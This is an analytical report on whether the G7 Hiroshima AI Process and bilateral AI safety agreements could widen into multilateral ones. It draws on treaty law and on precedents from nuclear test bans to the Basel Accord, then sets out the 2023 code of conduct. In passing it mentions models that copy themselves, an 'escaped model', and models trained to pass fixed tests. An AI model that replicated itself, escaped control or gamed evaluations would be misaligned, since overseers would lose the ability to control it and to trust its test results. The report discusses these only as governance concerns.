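# The Hiroshima AI Process and bilateral AI safety agreements as models for multilateral coordination between states

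## Kinds of agreement between states, and what it means to widen one

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, to settle how organisations should develop advanced artificial intelligence safely. Over the next three years, governments also made bilateral AI safety agreements. Allies made theirs mostly through the public bodies they had set up to test AI models, and the United States and China opened their own talks. Each arrangement began with a few states, and whether any could grow into an agreement among many depends partly on politics and partly on legal form.

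Governments have two main reasons to want agreements on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One is that harm crosses borders. A model trained in one country can help someone in a second attack computers in a third, whose government has no power to inspect the model or order a fix. The other is rivalry. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and money, so a government that requires tests may fear that its companies will fall behind those in a country that doesn't. Two governments might both prefer that both require tests, yet each hold back for fear of being the only one. An agreement helps only if it gives each side some assurance that the other will comply, because the same rivalry is also a reason to sign and then cheat.

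Three bodies come up often in this field. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty, and its leaders' statements are political promises. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, writes standards and collects data for its roughly forty member countries, most of them wealthy. The United Nations has 193 member states. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, which can make recommendations to members but generally cannot bind them.

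### Two parties, a few, or many

A bilateral agreement is between two governments, or between an agency of each. For AI, it is better to call an agreement among a small, selected group of states, such as the G7, a club agreement, and to keep "multilateral" for an agreement among many states that others can join on stated terms. Lawyers tend to call both kinds multilateral, and the Inner Temple Library, a law library in London, defines the word as "between several states". But a text that seven governments wrote for themselves, and that an eighth cannot join, raises different problems from a text that has a hundred parties and is open to more. To multilateralise a bilateral or club agreement is to carry its content into a multilateral one.

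Treaties vary in how open they are. According to the UN's *Treaty Handbook* (2012), treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General now generally allow every state to sign, but some restrict who may take part. A 1998 agreement on technical rules for vehicles, for example, admits only members of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, regional economic organisations set up by those members, and countries with consultative status at the commission.

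### Promises with and without legal force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the standard rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a convention, a protocol or something else (Article 2). The parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). The most important rule for widening an agreement is Article 34, under which a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. However, a treaty rule can come to bind outside states if it becomes customary international law.

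A political commitment is a public promise by a government that is not binding in international law. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that develops and codifies international law, is trying to clarify how such promises differ from treaties. Santalova, who attended the commission's session as an assistant to its Russian member, reproduces the ILC's provisional definition in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The definition covers any written agreement between states or international organisations, bilateral or multilateral, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law.

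The words "as such" are there for balance. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, his statement as chair of the drafting committee, Fife (2026) explained that a non-binding agreement can still have legal relevance. For instance, it can count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined, and it may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. The draft also covers agreements made by ministries and agencies, so it would include a text signed by two governments' AI testing bodies.

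Agencies usually work through a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written and generally non-binding arrangement on how two bodies will work together. The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* groups MOUs with joint statements and statements of intent, as informal texts that typically contain political commitments and may announce a plan to negotiate something binding later. But the title alone does not determine whether a document is binding, and the United Nations Treaty Collection includes memoranda of understanding in its list of names for binding instruments. Fife cited the dispute between Somalia and Kenya over their sea border, in which the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum was a treaty despite its title.

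Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the participants intended legal obligations. US federal regulations (eCFR) apply the same test, under which an international agreement requires an intention to be legally bound and political effect alone is not enough. The ILC's draft treats a text's own statement that it is not legally binding as "normally sufficient" evidence that it is not. The statement might not suffice if other provisions suggest otherwise, and Fife mentioned texts that disclaim legal force in one clause and provide for the settlement of disputes in another. Santalova describes two anti-piracy codes that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Mathias Forteau, the ILC's rapporteur on the topic, had written that a binding provision automatically turns the whole text into a treaty. After members raised the two codes, he undertook to address such exceptional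 cases in the commentary.

Even the word "agreement" is in dispute. In its submission to the ILC, the United States said it reserves "agreement", "shall" and "entry into force" for binding texts and calls non-binding ones "instruments" or "arrangements". It wants the commission to do the same. The commission has so far used "agreement" for both, which is convenient for comparing them. An American official who says an AI text is not an "agreement" may therefore mean only that it is not legally binding.

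Governments often choose non-binding agreements because they are quick to conclude. An American president can conclude one without the approval of Congress. The administration must send Congress the text afterwards and, with some exceptions, publish it if the agreement could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if designated members of the foreign affairs committees ask about it. A multilateral treaty usually needs a signature and then ratification, often with a parliament's approval in between. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and according to the United Nations handbook, there is generally no deadline for it.

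Some forms of cooperation need a treaty or another binding text. The United States gives as examples the allocation of intellectual property, duties to pay shared costs, and legal privileges and immunities for one state's personnel on another's territory. The last example is relevant to AI because a memorandum would not be enough if foreign inspectors needed immunity before they would visit a data centre.

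### Promises about states, and requests to companies

Private companies build most advanced AI models, so an agreement between governments affects those companies only indirectly. Governments can make promises about their own conduct, as in the US political declaration on military AI. The Potomac Officers Club's *New State Department Guidance Covers International Military AI Use*, published when the State Department released the declaration, describes it as a non-binding set of practices for states to follow in their own development and use of the technology. Governments can also jointly ask companies to do something, as the G7 did in 2023 with its voluntary code for AI developers. A government that joins such a request has done all it promised, regardless of how the companies respond.

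A promise to pass a law that compels companies is a promise about the state's own conduct, because it is the state that must legislate. A headline such as "countries agree on AI testing" could describe any of these kinds of agreement, though they require very different things.

### Four questions for any agreement

Four questions bring out most of what matters in an agreement of any size.

1. Who is bound? The answer should name the states, agencies or companies concerned, and should separate legal obligation from political promise.
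2. To do what? "Share test results within thirty days" is a commitment that a government can be seen to keep or break. "Promote responsible innovation" is not.
3. Who checks? Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. It can be as light as reading the other side's public reports or as heavy as admitting its inspectors.
4. What follows a breach? The United Nations convention of 1969 provides for the termination or suspension of a treaty as a consequence of its breach. After a broken political commitment the other side can protest, stop cooperating or leave. In practice these may look much alike, since many treaties come with no court and no penalties.

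An invented case illustrates the questions. Two countries, Northland and Southland, sign a two-page memorandum. Under it, each government will test any AI model before its armed forces use it, send the other the results within thirty days, and encourage its companies to publish their own safety tests. A final paragraph states that the memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations.

Only the two governments have made promises, and those promises are only political. The promises to test models and share results are specific, but a minister could fulfil the promise to encourage companies by giving a speech. Checking is weak where it matters most, because if Southland receives no results for a year, it cannot tell whether Northland has adopted no new models or has adopted several without testing them. If Northland broke its promises, Southland could withhold its own results, but this would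 hurt Northland only a little and would end most of the arrangement's benefits.

The two governments could turn the memorandum into a treaty by replacing "will" with "shall", deleting the final paragraph and ratifying it. This would change who is bound and in what sense, and make a breach more serious. It would not help with verification, because Southland still could not see inside Northland's army. A binding text that nobody can check may give a nervous rival less assurance than a modest political promise whose performance it can observe, though debates about AI agreements often treat legal force as the measure of seriousness.

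### Four ways to widen a small agreement

Suppose ten more countries become interested in the arrangement between Northland and Southland. It could spread in four ways, and the answers to the four questions may change when it does.

New parties can join the existing text. For treaties the usual method is accession, in which a state that did not sign the treaty consents to be bound in a single step. Article 15 of the United Nations convention allows this if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if all the parties later agree. So if the two countries had a treaty with no accession clause and no understanding about newcomers, either could keep a newcomer out. A non-binding text has no such formalities, so a government can endorse it if the others are willing. The drawback of this ease, which Fife touched on, is that states that join later may not share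 the intentions of those that negotiated the text.

New members can also weaken a treaty by attaching reservations, which are statements that exclude or modify a provision for the state making them. A state may attach one unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Where few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the basis that all of it would apply between all of them, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. Amending the treaty to suit newcomers can leave members with two sets of obligations, because a party that rejects the amendment stays bound by the old text.

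The second way is to copy the text pair by pair. Each new country signs its own version with Northland, and perhaps with others. Nobody has to convene a conference, and each pair can adjust the wording to what it is willing to share. However, connecting every pair among *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 66 for twelve countries and 18,528 for all the members of the UN. It is more likely that Northland would act as a hub and sign eleven memoranda. But then the other eleven countries would have promised one another nothing, and the versions may diverge as each pair revises its own. The result is still a set of bilateral agreements, however many countries it reaches.

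Governments can also copy the content of the agreement into a technical standard or a larger text without changing the original. An international organisation might adopt Northland's testing method as a recommended standard, or negotiators might write it into a chapter of a broader treaty. States that do not want to deal with Northland could then use the method, and companies could use it directly. The legal force may change in the process. A parliament may make a voluntary method compulsory, or a conference may weaken a firm duty into a recommendation. This approach works well for a testing procedure, but not for a promise to send results to a particular partner, which means little without that partner.

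Finally, a few powers can draft a treaty among themselves and open it to all states, as three nuclear powers did with their test ban in 1963. The drafters decide from the start who may join and how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that helped draw up a treaty must consent to its text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it unless they choose another rule. Working in a small group therefore gives each drafter a veto and avoids a vote at a large conference. A state that then signs subject to ratification has not yet taken on the treaty's duties, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

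The UN may still serve as depositary, the official keeper of a treaty. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General's general policy is to take on this role only for certain regional treaties and for treaties of worldwide interest adopted by the General Assembly or concluded by a UN-convened conference. Powers that drafted a treaty elsewhere would need his agreement, or could follow custom and deposit it with the state that hosted the talks. Persuading other governments to accept duties they did not help write is harder, since each is free to stay out.

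## Earlier agreements that grew from a few states to many, 1963 to 2015

Governments have expanded small agreements into wider ones on subjects as different as nuclear tests and bank capital. But the wider agreements might have come about anyway. In several of the cases below, many states were already asking for a wide agreement when two or three powers made their deal.

| Subject | Early deal | Wider agreement | Time between | Who checks |
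|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | US-UK-Soviet treaty, August 1963 | The same treaty, with about 125 parties | Three days until it opened to all | Each party, from outside |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Identical US and Soviet drafts, August 1967 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 11 months | International inspectors |
| Naval encounters | US-Soviet agreement, May 1972 | Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, April 2014 | 42 years | The navies themselves |
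| Bank capital | US-UK proposal, January 1987 | Basel Accord, July 1988 | 18 months | National supervisors, with peer reviews from 2012 |
| Climate | US-China announcement, November 2014 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 13 months | Expert review of national reports |
| Foreign investment | About 1,700 bilateral treaties | None; talks ended in December 1998 | None | Arbitrators, had it succeeded |

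### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee of five states. According to the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, they took eight years, partly because verification was difficult and partly because relations between East and West kept changing. The main technical obstacle was that outsiders could not reliably detect underground tests. Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union set the detection problem aside and banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the country.

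This choice made verification manageable without inspectors. Each party monitors the others with its own instruments, for example by sampling the air for debris. The treaty also bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes George Ball, the acting secretary of state, who explained to President Kennedy that without additional controls it would be difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

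The three governments signed the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) on 5 August 1963 and opened it to other states three days later, in London, Moscow and Washington. It needed only their three ratifications to enter into force, and did so on 10 October. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* records Rwanda's accession on 22 October 1963 and Suriname's in January 1993. Each of the original three can block an amendment, because amendments need a majority of all parties that includes all three. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

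The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty that many other states then joined, so the three powers plainly caused the treaty to exist in that form. The General Assembly had already been calling for a ban for years, and the three powers added the consent of the states that did most of the testing. Nearly all the other parties had no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing they were doing. France and China, which would have had to give up a good deal, stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty therefore changed less behaviour than its long list of parties suggests.

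The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how much the entry-into-force clause mattered. It covers underground tests too, and it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required far more of the states that joined. Non-nuclear members give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Again the demand for an agreement came first. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed rival drafts, and the talks made little progress while the two disagreed about nuclear sharing within NATO. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts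 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

The treaty opened for signature eleven months later. This is fairly good evidence that the superpowers' agreement caused the breakthrough, because the other governments had wanted a treaty throughout and only the superpowers' positions had changed. But non-nuclear states also influenced the text. They had demanded a duty to negotiate on disarmament, which was included in the revised drafts of January 1968 and became Article VI. Members also gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it, and it now has about 190 parties. France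 and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed one another closely at sea. The Federation of American Scientists describes aircraft passing near each other, ships bumping, and threatening movements by both sides. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the talks then took only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs held practical discussions away from political attention.

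Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972, ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance during surveillance. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A year later the governments added a protocol, which the State Department published as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1973), to protect non-military ships from simulated attacks as well. Verification took almost no effort, since the crew of a ship that had nearly been rammed knew what had happened. Officers from the two navies were to meet every year to review the incidents.

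Other governments did not join the 1972 agreement but copied it in separate agreements with the Soviet Union. Britain signed one in 1986, West Germany in 1988, and France, Italy and Canada in 1989. Their navies met the same Soviet ships and adopted much the same rules. As allies, these countries did not need such rules among themselves, so the separate agreements left no important gap. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union extended the idea to their armed forces in general through the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990).

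The step to a multilateral text took much longer. In January 1998 the United States and China signed an agreement that established a consultation mechanism on maritime safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It did not include detailed rules like those in the 1972 agreement. In April 2014, at a meeting in Qingdao, 21 navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of signals and safety procedures. Commanders who follow it avoid aiming weapons at ships they meet, much as they would under the US-Soviet agreement.

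The 1972 agreement gave the Pacific navies a tested model for the 2014 code, but calling it the cause would overstate its role. The navies worked on their text for more than a decade, and they could also draw on the general rules for preventing collisions at sea that every merchant captain follows. A US-China memorandum of November 2014 then moved content in the opposite direction, using the new multilateral code as a basis for bilateral rules on encounters between the two countries' warships.

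Agreements of this kind can survive a breakdown in relations, though the goodwill around them may fade. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes how American and Russian delegations toasted the fortieth anniversary together in Washington. By the fiftieth, Russia was at war in Ukraine, and the foundation's historian did not expect another joint celebration.

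### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Requiring more capital makes banks safer but lending more expensive, so a country that acts alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage. Mandatory tests for AI models raise much the same problem.

The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 brought large American banks close to failure. Congress agreed to provide more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries, but in return it insisted on tighter capital rules for American banks. It also told regulators to seek similar rules abroad. In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the matter with the central bank governors who met in Basel, Switzerland. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, reports that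 Volcker suggested a minimum capital ratio of 5 per cent and that the governors rejected it. The Basel Committee, which brought together bank supervisors from the Group of Ten (G10) wealthy countries, kept studying the question.

The Americans then turned to the Bank of England, which already used a similar system. On 8 January 1987 the two countries' regulators published a joint proposal that weighted each type of asset by risk and required capital in proportion to the weighted total. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England said it hoped Japan and the rest of the G10 would follow. It presented the proposal as a response to growing demands from international banks for competitors to face the same rules.

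The inducements also included a thinly veiled threat that banks under different rules might lose access to New York and London, according to *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011). The United States delayed licences for several Japanese banks, and Japan joined the negotiations even though its finance ministry saw no need for higher capital. Japanese banks held shares that had risen greatly in value, and Japan's negotiators won a concession that let the banks count part of the unrealised gains as capital. The negotiators had wanted 70 per cent, and the three countries settled on 45 per cent in September 1987.

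The Basel Committee agreed on a draft that December, and the G10 governors approved the final accord in July 1988. Its smaller members had little influence on the outline. Markus Lusser of the Swiss National Bank complained that this process could make countries less willing to cooperate in the long run.

Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank had lent $100 million to companies, weighted at 100 per cent, and held $100 million of an OECD government's bonds, weighted at zero. Its risk-weighted assets would be $100 million, so it would need $8 million of capital, at least half of it in the strictest category.

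Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the US-UK deal mattered. As Blom summarises the debate, Norton thought the deal sped up a process that European harmonisation was already driving, and Kapstein saw the accord as a shared response to the risks of international banking. Oatley and Nabors emphasised American power and the threat of exclusion from the US market. Blom thinks Norton underrates the deal, but that the final accord was more than a surrender to American wishes. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* does not mention the deal and describes a consensus among the committee's members.

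The two countries probably determined when the others agreed to the standard, and much of its outline, but they did not invent its content. In 1987 the Bank of England acknowledged that the proposal drew on two years of work in the Basel Committee. UK Parliament's *International Banking Supervision*, from the same year, records the government saying that it had also drawn on discussions in Brussels, and that it was too early to know what the next steps might be. Amrein traces risk weights to earlier domestic and European work, including a European scheme with three categories. The committee had been calculating banks' ratios since 1984, so some common standard might well have emerged without the deal. But Amrein also finds that the bilateral agreement bypassed the committee, presented it with a fait accompli and greatly accelerated its talks.

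The accord spread far beyond the G10. The Bank for International Settlements writes that virtually all countries with active international banks introduced it, and the Cato Institute puts the number at more than 100. The countries outside the G10 had not negotiated the accord, and it disadvantaged many of them because a foreign-currency loan to a government outside the OECD had a weight of 100 per cent, against zero for the debt of an OECD government. One likely reason they adopted it anyway is that banks wanting to do business in the main financial centres needed home supervision that regulators there would accept.

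National supervisors checked the ratios, and in 1993 the committee confirmed that the large international banks of the G10 met the minimum. Systematic peer reviews of members' rules began only in 2012. By then banks had long since learned to comply with the original accord while taking risks that its ratio did not measure. Blom describes how they moved towards activities that did not appear on their balance sheets and so required no capital.

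### Climate

On 12 November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its net emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Together, the two countries produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (White House, 2014), they also committed to work with other countries towards an agreement at the UN conference in Paris the following year. Nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015.

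The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) calls the two countries' leadership "a major contributor" to that result. Both governments had an interest in saying so, but the claim can be partly tested against the order of the texts. UN members opened the negotiations in Durban in 2011, and the later Beijing announcement repeats the wording of their Durban mandate on the legal form of the future agreement. In Warsaw in 2013, they asked every country to prepare its own national contribution, which became the central mechanism of the Paris Agreement. The conference and the agreement's basic design therefore did not come from the Beijing announcement.

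The announcement had a clearer effect on how duties were divided among countries. The UN climate convention of 1992 rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which had long separated the duties of rich and poor countries. IISD (2014), a research institute, reported that the two presidents had added a reference to differing national circumstances, which allowed duties to change as countries grew richer. Other countries found it hard to reject a compromise between the largest rich emitter and the largest developing one. A UN conference in Lima used this formula a month later, and Article 2 of the Paris Agreement contains it.

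The United States and China also brought the agreement into force sooner. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions. The two countries, which accounted for about 38 per cent of emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) likewise credits their joint statements with contributing significantly to its early entry into force.

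Other states found it easy to join because each one sets its own target. A party must submit a target and report on its progress, but does not have to meet the target. Experts review the reports, and a committee can offer help but cannot punish anyone. Leaving has also proved easy. Christie notes in *Basel Under Siege* that Donald Trump has withdrawn the United States twice. Christie expects the bank rules to withstand political pressure better because they are technical and change slowly.

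### The investment agreement that failed

In a bilateral investment treaty, two countries agree to protect investments by each other's companies. These treaties typically promise a company compensation if the host government seizes its property, and let the company take the government to international arbitration. By the late 1990s there were about 1,700 of these treaties, and they had many provisions in common. In May 1995 the OECD's members set out to negotiate a Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which non-members could also join. They planned to finish within two years. According to Rugman's *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, G7 leaders endorsed the effort at their Halifax summit that June.

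Negotiators saw their task mainly as combining existing provisions. UNCTAD's *Lessons from the MAI* (1999), a study by the UN's trade and development body, explains why it proved harder. Fewer than a tenth of the bilateral treaties were between OECD members, so most of these governments had made such promises to developing countries but not to one another. The new agreement also went beyond protecting investments and would have given foreign companies a right to enter markets on the same terms as local ones, unless a government listed an exception. Members asked for so many exceptions that the agreement seemed unlikely to open markets any further.

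Familiar clauses also met unexpected resistance. Bilateral treaties had long required compensation for measures equivalent to expropriation, and negotiators considered the clause innocuous. Then the American company Ethyl Corporation used similar provisions in the North American trade agreement to sue Canada for restricting a fuel additive on environmental and health grounds. Campaign groups concluded that the new agreement would let companies challenge ordinary regulation. They circulated drafts online and lobbied members of parliament. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, argues that the critics misjudged some of the agreement's likely effects, but agrees that their opposition mattered alongside the governments' own disagreements.

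By then few were willing to defend the agreement. Companies lost interest once negotiators had excluded most tax matters and it was clear that the agreement would bring no significant new liberalisation immediately. Investors faced no serious problems within the OECD, and the main benefit would have come from developing countries, which took no part in the talks apart from a few observers. UNCTAD cites one negotiator's view that the success of the negotiations "would have the same result as their failure". The OECD decides by consensus, so a single government could end the talks. France withdrew in October 1998, and the members abandoned the negotiations in December.

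UNCTAD concluded that a network of similar bilateral treaties does not show that governments are ready for a multilateral one. Governments tend to regard a bilateral treaty as a special arrangement between two parties and a multilateral treaty as closer to legislation, so they may refuse a clause in a multilateral treaty even after accepting it in many bilateral ones.

### Conditions for widening, and how AI differs

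Any list of conditions is tentative because there is only one failure to compare with the successes. Strong enforcement does not distinguish the successes from the failure. The failed investment agreement would have had the strongest enforcement of all, which was one reason people opposed it, while the Paris Agreement has almost none. The need for consensus does not distinguish them either, because the Basel Committee and the Paris conference also worked by consensus.

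A better explanation starts with whether the early parties needed other states to join. American and British regulators could not protect their banks from Japanese competition by themselves, and the United States and China could not stop climate change while other countries' emissions grew. OECD governments did not need the investment agreement because their bilateral treaties remained in force. Outsiders also need a reason to join. In banking, the reason was access to markets. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. For the test ban and the Paris Agreement, it was probably enough that joining demanded little of them.

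The successful agreements were also modest in content. The test ban left out underground explosions, and the 1988 accord set a minimum ratio that many banks already met. The investment agreement, however, added new duties on market entry to the familiar ones on protection. Finally, the early parties to the successful agreements included states whose conduct caused much of the problem, while the investment talks largely excluded the developing countries whose behaviour the agreement was ultimately meant to change.

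Some AI commitments could meet these conditions, but AI lacks several features that helped the agreements on warships and banks. When two navies meet at sea, both see what happens, and an officer who breaks the rules can expect the same treatment in return. A dangerous test result or an escaped model may be known only to the company concerned. Naval captains also take orders from the state, while most developers of advanced AI are private. Finally, a navy loses no military strength when it stops aiming guns at passing ships, but a country that delays a powerful model might lose part of its lead.

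The bank regulators could build on established accounting and had legal power to examine banks' books, but they still struggled for years to agree on what counted as capital. No comparable unit exists for the danger of an AI model, and a company could train a model to pass a fixed test, much as banks arranged their business around a fixed ratio. Supervisors could also refuse a licence to a foreign bank that wanted a branch in New York. A government can similarly restrict a foreign AI service, but this does little about a model that anyone can download or that a rival state uses at home. The accord gave banks more than four years to comply, but AI developers replace their leading models much faster.

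The military stakes of advanced AI are closer to those of nuclear testing than to those of banking or naval encounters. But the negotiators of 1963 could ban the tests they could detect from abroad and leave the rest for later. Developers train and test AI models inside data centres, where outsiders can observe very little, so an AI agreement limited to what other states can detect from abroad might leave out most of the conduct that worries governments.

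## What the G7 agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, 2023

In 2023 the G7 governments wrote voluntary guidance for the organisations that build advanced AI, most of them private companies. The governments promised rather little about their own conduct, and they did not address how a country could find out what happens in other countries' data centres.

### From the summit to the code

AI rules were on the G7's agenda before the Hiroshima summit. Digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April, and their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) had an attached plan for interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI. Different countries' AI rules are interoperable when they are compatible enough that a company can reuse much of the same work to satisfy several governments.

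On 19 May the leaders discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, over a working lunch that also covered the world economy and trade. They agreed that ministers should take up the subject promptly and report within the year, according to *Ｇ７広島サミット* ("G7 Hiroshima Summit") by Japan's Cabinet Office (2023). The communiqué of 20 May told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that runs practical projects. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation from abroad, and responsible use. They did not list weapons or cyberattacks. They also noted that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary among members, and repeated this reservation in December.

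The OECD then sent the members a questionnaire. *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of the year. G7 ministers summarised the results in their statement of 7 September 2023. The members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They hoped for higher productivity, more innovation, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. A survey like this can help negotiators by showing where governments' priorities overlap, but it can't show how likely or serious any of the harms are.

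In the same statement, the ministers published ten draft principles for developers and committed to writing a code of conduct. Over the next seven weeks, negotiators changed "endeavor to identify" vulnerabilities to "identify and mitigate", added incident reporting to information sharing, and introduced an eleventh principle on training data, personal data and intellectual property. They loosened the text elsewhere by adding the condition "where technically feasible" to watermarking and "where appropriate" to the adoption of technical standards.

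On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a statement, a set of guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). In the statement, they "welcome" the principles and the code, call on developers to commit to the code, and instruct ministers to complete a Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of the year.

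| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Leaders | Told ministers to set up the process |
| 7 September | Ministers | Welcomed the OECD report and published ten draft principles |
| 30 October | Leaders | Welcomed eleven guiding principles and the Code of Conduct |
| 1 December | Ministers | Endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework and set out a work plan |
| 6 December | Leaders | Endorsed the framework and the work plan |

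Summaries sometimes confuse these dates. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, writes in *Hiroshima AI Process* that the leaders agreed the framework on 30 October, but the timeline on the same page gives December. The difference matters because only the December texts include principles for everyone who uses advanced AI.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and lists eleven actions, each with a short heading and an explanation. It never uses "shall", the usual verb in binding texts. It often uses "should", and it uses "are encouraged to" for softer requests. In a few places, the governments wrote that organisations "commit to" something. The only "must" applies to states, which "must abide by" their existing human rights obligations. The word "appropriate"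 occurs in ten of the eleven actions.

Actions 1 and 2 deal with risk assessment. Throughout development, companies should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks". This includes testing by independent outsiders as well as their own staff, for example through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies should run the tests in secure environments at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and keep a record of them. The G7 names seven kinds of risk:

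- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harm to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and other harms to individuals and communities
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community.

Companies "commit to devote attention to" these risks "as appropriate". This is one of the weakest duties in the code, although "commit" is one of its firmest verbs. After release, companies should monitor their systems for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 only encourages them to consider rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

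Self-copying models and weapons are very different from the topics the leaders had suggested in May. One likely source is the promises that American AI companies, including Inflection AI, made at the White House in July 2023. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code built on those promises and would put them into practice globally. If Inflection was right, some of the content had already moved from an arrangement between the US government and American companies into an agreement among the G7.

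Action 3, on public reporting, is worded more firmly. Companies should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases", covering the company's evaluations, the system's capabilities and limitations, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. Outsiders can at least see whether a report exists, which makes this action easier to check than most of the others. But the G7 did not define a significant release, and each company decides how much its report reveals.

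Action 4, on information sharing and incident reporting, begins with "Work towards", the most tentative opening in the code. Companies should share evaluation reports, and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, with one another and with governments, civil society and academics. The G7 set no deadline, named no office to receive the reports and did not explain what counts as an incident. It also said that reporting should safeguard intellectual property, which gives companies a reason to withhold information.

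Under action 5, on internal governance, companies should "develop, implement and disclose" risk management policies, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. The G7 also uses "are expected to" here, which sounds stronger than "are encouraged to", but companies face no consequence for failing to meet the expectation.

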